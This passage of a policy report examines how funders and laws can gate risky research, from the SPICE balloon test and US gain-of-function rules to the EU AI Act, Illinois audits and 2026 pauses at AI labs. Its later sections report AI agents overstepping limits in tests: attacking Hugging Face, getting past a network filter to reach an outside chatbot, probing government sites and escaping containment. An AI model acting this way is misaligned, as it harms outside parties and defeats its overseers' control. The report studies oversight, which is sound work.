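The last three criteria come from the four process dimensions of responsible innovation: the first of the three from reflexivity, the second from anticipation and responsiveness, and the third from inclusion. The team could not launch its balloon until it had addressed all four dimensions, whereas a Horizon 2020 team could neglect them without penalty.

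After the "passed pending" decision, the universities involved announced in September that they expected to run the test within months. Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign website, reported that environmental groups then wrote to Chris Huhne, the climate minister, to say that the test went against a decision not to carry out large-scale geoengineering tests. The test was postponed, and in May 2012 the team cancelled it. The laboratory and computer work continued.

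Members of the team gave different reasons for the cancellation. Hugh Hunt, an engineer at Cambridge, blamed the funder. "It's their money so we can't spend it" without approval, he told Physics World in *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, and the team had had enough of waiting. Matt Watson, the project's leader, said in a statement that no international agreement governed such tests, that a patent application created a possible conflict of interest, and that consulting the public properly would take too long. A reader reposted his statement in the discussion thread of Carana (2012), *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*.

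Hunt and two others had applied for the patent, on equipment for spraying particles from a balloon, before anyone proposed SPICE. The funders knew of this interest before they awarded the grant, according to The Conversation, but some of the team learned the details only much later. Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, but even the appearance of private gain could harm a project that had to win public trust.

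The gate was probably enough to stop the test. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that failing to clear it justified a postponement. Watson explained that a postponement amounted to cancellation because the team needed the results for computer models it had to finish before the project ended, so the results lost value with every month of delay. The patent gave the team another reason not to persist. The panel never refused permission, but it asked for more work, and the team ran out of time to do the experiment.

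EPSRC had added the gate after choosing the project, when the researchers already expected to run the test. Macnaghten's main lesson for research councils is that timing is critical. He also warns that governing research is hard to separate from questions about its eventual use. The public discussion groups he reported on in December 2012 support this, because participants worried much more about what governments might later do with the technology than about water from a balloon.

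Stopping one test did not settle whether such research should happen. In 2022 a US start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without consulting any funder's panel. In 2025 another British public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021) argues that delay also does harm, since the technique might one day reduce the damage from climate change. That harm was small for a single water spray, but would be considerable if every outdoor test were stopped.

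### Pausing research on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for certain experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The risk that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic was a mainstream concern in those years (Reason, 2025).

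The pause also halted useful work. MERS does not naturally infect ordinary mice, so researchers who want to test a vaccine in mice may first adapt the virus to them, which gives it a new host. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later exempted several of the projects it had halted. In December 2017 it lifted the pause, and the health department began to review the riskiest proposals individually. Only a handful went through that review, and critics took this as a sign that the definition was now too narrow.

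In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a policy. Offenders could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). NIH told grant holders to search their work for experiments that might qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, nearly 11 months late, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

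#### The rules since July 2026

Under the new policy, the United States Government (2026) will not fund research on a biological agent if the research is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and is intended to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct agent.

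Researchers have to declare in writing whether their proposal meets this definition. If it might, they assess the risks and benefits with a committee at their institution, and an independent federal body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days. A team that finds during a project that its work may meet the definition has to stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal does not meet the definition. By contrast, according to the study of the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants, there were no known ethics audits in seven years.

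The independent body addresses an old weakness, which is that each agency has until now judged research it wanted to fund. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that agencies would no longer be able to mark their own homework, as reported in Huxiu's Chinese translation of a *Science* news report (2026). According to the report, the government would set up the body by 26 October 2026.

#### Too broad and too narrow

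Earlier US rules applied mainly to listed pathogens, while the new ones apply to any biological agent that could produce the listed outcomes. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes this as a shift from a list to a broader judgement of risk. A general definition covers dangers that the people drafting a list did not foresee, but it is harder to apply because researchers may not know whether it covers their work.

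The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said the order would discourage "subjective interpretation". But people can reasonably disagree about which consequences are significant, so whoever applies the new definition will still have to interpret it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, told *Science* that the policy could be both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objected that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce and run it to find out.

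The suspensions support part of this criticism. NIH said that 40 projects it had halted in 2025 would stay suspended, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so few scientists expect it to cause a sudden epidemic. According to the *Science* report, NIH also stopped some antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly. The suspensions last until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy allows 180 days for the guidance, so a project halted in mid-2025 could stay suspended for a year and a half before anyone decides whether it was dangerous.

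Other research remains outside the ban. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report such experiments even when somebody else pays for them. The government only strongly encourages institutions that take none to follow similar procedures, and says it needs new legislation to stop private work. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. A team can therefore use AI to design a dangerous virus, and the ban applies once the team proposes to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials will monitor the use of AI in this area but have not banned it.

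Nobody knows whether either pause prevented an outbreak. What they demonstrably did was halt particular experiments, something RRI never did in Horizon 2020.

### Money reserved for a goal

A funder can also steer research by paying for more of what it wants. Horizon 2020's founding regulation set a target of giving small and medium-sized companies at least 20 per cent of the combined budgets for industrial technologies and societal challenges. The target affected who received the money more than what they studied, but it gave officials a figure to meet.

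Horizon Europe went further with five missions, on cancer, adaptation to climate change, oceans and waters, soil, and climate-neutral cities. By law, the missions could receive up to 10 per cent of the budget for global challenges and industry in the first three years. The cities mission has the clearest goal, at least 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030. The Commission selected 112 cities to take part, 12 of them outside the EU.

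von Schomberg and Böschen count missions among the few instruments that EU policymakers have for giving research a direction. They want a substantial budget for them in the next programme, along with compulsory expert help in practising RRI. The missions do combine a goal with money, which RRI mostly lacked. But a city becomes climate-neutral by replacing boilers, buses and power stations, and a research budget pays for little of that. Even if a city reaches the goal, it will be hard to tell how much the research contributed. A project that would have received money anyway can also apply under a mission's name, and then the label has changed but the research has not.

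For AI, the closest equivalent is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It supports alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Applicants could ask for up to £1 million, and some could also get computing time. In February 2026 the government said the fund had grown to £27 million, with new money from OpenAI and others, and announced its first 60 grants.

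Those projects have been running for less than a year, which is too short to judge their results. The fund has at least used public money to pay people to work on a named set of problems. It does not require AI companies, even those that contributed to it, to use the findings.

### What the cases had and RRI did not

| Case | What the funder named | Who could decide | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
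| Article 19 | Three kinds of research on human reproduction; non-civil work | EU legislators, then the Commission for each grant | No funding |
| SPICE | One outdoor test | EPSRC, advised by a panel | The test could not start |
| US pathogen rules | Experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous | The White House and funding agencies; an independent body for doubtful cases | Suspension; up to five years without grants |
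| EU missions | Five goals | The Commission, up to a legal limit | Calls for proposals with a budget |
| Alignment Project | Problems in controlling AI systems | The AI Security Institute | Grants and computing time |
| RRI in Horizon 2020 | Six general keys | Nobody in particular | Usually none |

SPICE is evidence that funders should not replace reflection and consultation with bans. A ban on dangerous experiments would not have stopped the balloon test, which was safe and legal. The objections came up only because the panel also asked about future uses, and this process had some effect because EPSRC could postpone the test.

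But the consequence in SPICE was unclear, and the resulting wait ruined the experiment. If the funder had said what the team still had to deliver, by what date, and who would then decide, the researchers might have met the conditions or received a definite refusal. Either would have been fairer than the wait.

### What could a funder of AI exclude or gate?

The same approach would work for AI only where a funder can describe the activity well enough for two reviewers, reading the same proposal separately, to agree on whether it qualifies. Some activities are much easier to describe than others:

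| Activity | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it | Gate: a panel decides before release, because nobody can recall the copies | Other scientists need open models to check results |
| Giving AI agents unsupervised access to the internet | Gate: the agents pass a permissions test first | Agents may behave differently outside the test |
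| Letting agents train new models without a person's approval | Exclude, or gate each run above a set size | Ordinary software already adjusts training settings automatically |
| Training a model to design more dangerous pathogens | Exclude | Vaccine researchers use similar data and methods |
| Making AI more capable | None | The description fits nearly every project |

A frightened government would be most likely to make a mistake with the last row. A ban on research that could make AI dangerous would be vague in the same way as the US policy's phrase "significant negative societal consequences". Applicants would have to guess what it covered, and the most cautious would drop projects that nobody wanted to stop. The ban could even stop safety research, because a group that builds a deceptive chatbot to study deception deliberately makes a model worse, much as a vaccine researcher adapts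 a virus to mice.

A ministry can test some of this cheaply by asking two panels to apply the draft rule independently to last year's AI proposals and counting how often they disagree. If the rule covers 50 proposals but specialists are worried about only three, it is too broad, and if it misses those three, it is also too narrow. The ministry should then revise the definition before suspending any grants, and set a deadline for deciding doubtful cases so that a harmless project does not lose 18 months.

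In the invented project on AI research agents, the ministry could fund work inside a closed test environment from the start and require the project to pass a gate before allowing internet access. The call for proposals should mention this gate, to avoid EPSRC's mistake of adding one after choosing the project. An outside panel would review the results of the permissions test and have, say, 30 days to approve access, refuse it, or approve it with stated conditions. If the panel refused, the team could still finish the rest of its research, as the SPICE team did.

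### How much AI research can a public budget move?

Public funders can withhold only their own money, and most of the money in AI belongs to companies. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, although universities remained the leading source of highly cited research. Public funders therefore have much more influence over academic work than over the most capable models.

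A public funder's influence also depends on the size of the field. Suppose a government moves €20 million a year from general AI research to a few neglected safety problems. If everyone else spends €10 billion a year on AI research, the government has redirected about 0.2 per cent of the total. But if everyone else spends only €80 million a year on those problems, the same decision enlarges that field by a quarter. Most governments will therefore achieve more by funding neglected research than by refusing to fund popular research, provided there are enough good researchers to take the money and they would not have done the same work anyway.

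Refusing support is still worthwhile for a public funder that does not want to add to a danger, and it matters most where researchers have few alternatives. The best example is public computing. Many university groups cannot afford to rent enough processors to train a large model, so a national supercomputer may be their only option. The centre that runs it also has firmer control than a grant funder, because it can allocate computing time in instalments and close an account within minutes, whereas a team may already have spent its grant before the funder intervenes.

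If the agents team needed 900,000 processor hours, for instance, the centre could release 300,000 for work in the closed environment and the rest after the permissions test. The centre would need access to the team's records, because it can easily see how many hours a job uses but not what the agents are doing. A team with a rich sponsor could run the same experiment on a commercial cloud provider, and a frontier AI developer would never have applied to the centre for processor hours.

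## How much of this can reach companies that do not need public grants?

A public funder's conditions have little effect on the largest AI companies, because no grant it could realistically offer is worth much to them. Governments can still constrain these companies through law. In 2026 the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly outside audits, and California sued OpenAI over the way it tests its models. But the new rules apply more strongly to models that companies release or use than to models they are still training and testing. At that stage the companies' own managers mostly decided whether to stop, and in 2026 they usually stopped after something had gone wrong.

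### What a grant is worth to a company

Recipients will accept a condition only if the offer it comes with is worth more to them than the burden of complying. The offer's value is what they gain over their best alternative, so a grant is worth little to anyone who can easily get the money elsewhere.

The team in the constructed example wants a €4 million public grant. If the permissions test costs €150,000 and the team's best alternative is €1 million from a foundation that sets no conditions, the public grant leaves the team €2.85 million better off after paying for the test, so it complies.

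Now suppose a frontier AI developer plans the same research, and the test would cause a one-month delay to a product with expected sales of €1.2 billion a year. The delay would cost about €100 million in sales, 25 times the grant. The developer would do better to refuse the grant and start work.

A public grant would add little to what the largest technology companies already spend. Horizon 2020 spent nearly €80 billion over seven years, or about €11.4 billion a year, on every field from cancer to nuclear energy. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to a count in Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. Even at $1.20 to the euro, that is more than 50 times Horizon 2020's yearly budget. Most of the companies' money goes on data centres and chips, so the comparison exaggerates how much they spend on research.

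OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four, but they also raise large sums from investors. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that put venture capital for California's AI industry at $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to those two companies. A government could get a company's attention by offering it Horizon 2020's entire yearly budget, but that would leave nothing for other recipients.

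### Motives, secrecy and competition

Research on RRI in firms gives some idea of the obstacles a substitute for public grants must overcome. Judging by the company trial by Flipse and colleagues, unwilling researchers need not be the main one. The doubts that Blok and Lemmens raised about secrecy and investors look more serious. Their argument was largely theoretical, but Anthropic's defence of redacting METR's findings supports their point about secrecy.

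Competition also makes caution more burdensome for a company that acts alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, "in Iowa or elsewhere". He doubted that the safety benefits justified this burden for a company acting alone, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports.

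OpenAI made a similar point on 30 November 2026, when it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. It cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The argument is reasonable, although OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals slowed down. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

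### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers have to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties still apply if the developer releases the model under an open licence, according to a summary of the rules by the news site Arab48 (2026).

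Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It commits signatories to assess risks such as cyberattack and loss of control, and to report to the Commission on each model around the time of its release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must still obey the Act.

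The Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August.

One set of requests concerned safety, including security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The letters were mild in form. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Receiving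 one does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law.

#### The price of breaking the rules

A fine works like a grant in reverse, because the company weighs what it might lose against the cost of compliance. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a hypothetical turnover of €20 billion could therefore lose €600 million. If the delay from complying would cost it €100 million, as in the earlier example, and it considers only money, it will comply when it thinks the chance of a maximum fine is above one in six. That is a high probability for a first offence by a company with good lawyers.

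But a law that binds every competitor also makes compliance cheaper. Much of the €100 million loss came from customers who would switch to a rival during the delay. If rivals have to run the same test, most customers will wait, and the delay might cost only €20 million. The developer then has reason to comply if it sees more than a one-in-30 chance of the maximum fine. A grant condition can't reduce the loss in this way because it applies only to those who take the grant. The Commission's power to restrict sales gives the developer another reason to comply, since losing the European market could cost more than any fine.

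#### Before a model goes on the market

It is less certain how far the Act applies to research inside a company, even apart from its exemption for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But once a company puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it has to assess risks that may arise from the model's development as well as its use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The rules are better suited to models that a company eventually sells than to models it keeps for itself.

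The cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved two models that OpenAI was testing, one of which it had not released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks that their models carried out during tests, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports, so it evidently does not regard testing as a private matter. But Virkkunen's advice in the same report, that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous, would not have protected Hugging Face from an attack during testing.

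### Yearly audits in Illinois

An Illinois law reaches further into AI companies' research, at least on paper. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. It follows similar laws in California and New York but is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits. Its main duties fall on companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. A company doesn't have to be based in Illinois to be covered, as long as people there can use its models.

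These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the chance that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. It must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, and a grant panel would rarely see anything comparable from a company.

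From 1 January 2028, an outside auditor with no financial conflict of interest must check every year whether the company follows its framework, and the company must publish a redacted summary. Most of the other duties start on the same date, but a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk starts a year earlier, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

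One weakness of the law is that the company writes the framework that the auditor checks, so it could pass every audit by promising little and doing what it promised. The penalties are also small. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* reports a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first sum is about 1 per cent of the cost of the delay in the example above, so the law depends on embarrassing companies and on what other authorities do with the published findings.

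The third weakness is that "internal use" may not cover a model still being trained or tested, though it clearly covers an agent that helps a company's own engineers. OpenAI treats research and internal deployment as separate stages, and its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A court might read the phrase broadly, but the state would first have to persuade it to do so.

The law may already have had some effect. OpenAI endorsed the bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But writing a framework is easier than following it, and the first audits are more than a year away.

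### An older law, used against testing

California has challenged how a company conducts AI research using legal claims that do not depend on a definition of AI. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. Both claims concern how the company secured and monitored its tests, so they apply whether or not it ever sold the models. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

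California wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also seeks $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted only the roughly 80 incidents the state alleges, the penalty would be about $200,000. OpenAI would barely notice that sum, so a court order on how it may test its models would matter far more.

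Even before the suit, the investigation had a practical advantage over voluntary disclosure because it could demand information by subpoena, whereas an embedded evaluator can only ask again for a document the company has withheld. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has also opened an investigation of several AI companies, and lawyers expect it to compel testimony and documents.

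However, lawsuits come late. Hugging Face had already suffered the attack, and the court may take years to decide whether OpenAI did anything unlawful. A company can still learn from a lawsuit against a rival, but only about dangers that someone has already sued over.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

Governments can also influence companies as customers. If a ministry spends €200 million a year with a supplier whose turnover is €20 billion, it provides 1 per cent of the supplier's income. That gives it some influence, especially if other governments copy its terms, but not enough to make the company accept a delay costing €100 million unless losing the contract would also cost it other business. Most buyers set standards for the product they receive, but to affect research, the contract would have to cover how the supplier trains and tests models the government may never buy.

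Governments may also use this influence for other ends. A White House memorandum requires suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, modify or degrade AI systems that US forces depend on, according to the notes to Poddtoppen's *The White House In Audio*. The memorandum also tells the government to use several suppliers at once, which makes it easier to drop one whose practices it dislikes. But the approval requirement protects military operations, and it could even prevent a developer from quickly withdrawing a model it had found to be unsafe.

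Offering public computing gives public bodies little influence over companies that own some of the world's largest data centres. Public data can give them more, because companies cannot always buy a substitute. A company that wants to train a medical model on a national health service's records cannot get the same patients' records elsewhere, so the health service could demand tests in return for access. This would give it influence over that model, but perhaps not over anything else the company does.

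Insurers could in theory examine a company's precautions before covering it, as grant panels do before awarding money. If insurance costs €50 million a year for a laboratory with secure test environments and €80 million for one without, a developer saves money as long as those environments cost less than €30 million a year. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and rare disasters provide few. A rich company can also bear the risk itself unless the law requires insurance.

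Investors can withhold more money from these companies than anyone else can, but they also have the strongest reason not to, because a fund that insists on a slower schedule may lose its place to one that does not. A large lawsuit could change this by making careless testing look expensive. Until then, investors are more likely to ask about release dates than about testing.

### What companies did without being forced

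#### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, once included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised safety roadmaps and public risk reports instead.

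Competition prompted this change, not an accident. Outsiders could verify it by comparing the two texts, but they could not hold Anthropic to the earlier one. A grant condition would have bound the company until the grant ended, but it was free to change a voluntary promise once it judged that keeping it might put it at too great a disadvantage.

#### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI slowed model development twice within two months. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, attributes the first slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

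The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run did not shut down automatically as it should have, and it continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Other press reports, such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed government websites.

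OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, and later announced that its most capable models would train on stored copies of web pages instead of having live internet access. Before this decision, the company had teams of AI agents attack its training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

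This was a real and costly change in how the company does its research, and it was close to what outsiders had been demanding. In September an OpenAI security engineer had complained that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling the company to just disconnect its models. He took this as a sign of how little the public understood about training.

#### The pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also began restricting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy.

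Anthropic separately delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If that is right, it is a rare case of a company slowing down before anything forced it to, though only Anthropic knows the original schedule.

#### The White House accord

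On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team's and the auditor's reports. Controls during training would cover the work that the AI Act and Illinois may miss.

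The accord is not legally binding. It has no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't name the auditors or specify what they should test, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Public alarm about the summer's incidents had been growing, and the administration preferred what Trump called "self-policing" to new legislation. The scheme he had ordered in June for the government to examine models before release was also voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

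The signatories have since agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but they will find it harder to learn whether the auditor was any good, because the findings go to the board.

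OpenAI has cited the accord as one reason for admitting its four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced the company to act, while Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing it to do anything. Both may be right, since a company can respond to pressure without being legally required to.

### Did internal process work, or only accidents?

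| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition | The wording of both policies |
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack; signs of Astra's hacking ability | Much about the attack, little about the pause |
| Anthropic suspends riskier training | Followed break-ins during tests | Mainly Anthropic's own account |
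| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI's published timeline |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Worrying results in internal tests | That the model did not come out |
| Anthropic delays new models by six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Only that Anthropic announced it |
| White House accord | Public and political concern | The text, and later whether auditors are in place |

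GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that internal process can delay risky work. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI did not need a complaint from an outside victim to act. The August pause also rested partly on a measurement, although OpenAI began releasing the original Astra with restrictions soon afterwards.

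OpenAI now describes something close to a stage gate. Under *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside customers get it. The company's safety advisers "may" review these decisions, and a committee of its parent foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI had argued in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. It described a full safety case, the kind of structured argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

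The case against the companies is that most of this came after the damage. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and kept testing stronger models although it knew its security could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested these allegations, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have reacted sooner to containment failures. It introduced its new rule on internet access three months after the attack that showed the rule was needed.

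The incident of 20 September fits both accounts. OpenAI's monitoring quickly detected something that a careless company would have missed. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the company stopped the wider training programme only afterwards. OpenAI also decided for itself that its repairs were good enough to resume.

On balance, the record supports the harsher account of the training pauses and the kinder account of the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The reason for the difference may be commercial. A company that releases an unreliable model risks losing its customers' trust, so it has its own reason to delay the release. During training, more of the risk falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, who have no contract with the company and no say in its schedule.

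OpenAI could settle more of this by publishing how many models have come up for review at each stage, how many it delayed or refused, and the date of each decision. If some refusals came before any known incident, they could be credited to the review process. An auditor in Illinois could ask for the same records in 2028 if the company had promised in its framework to keep them.
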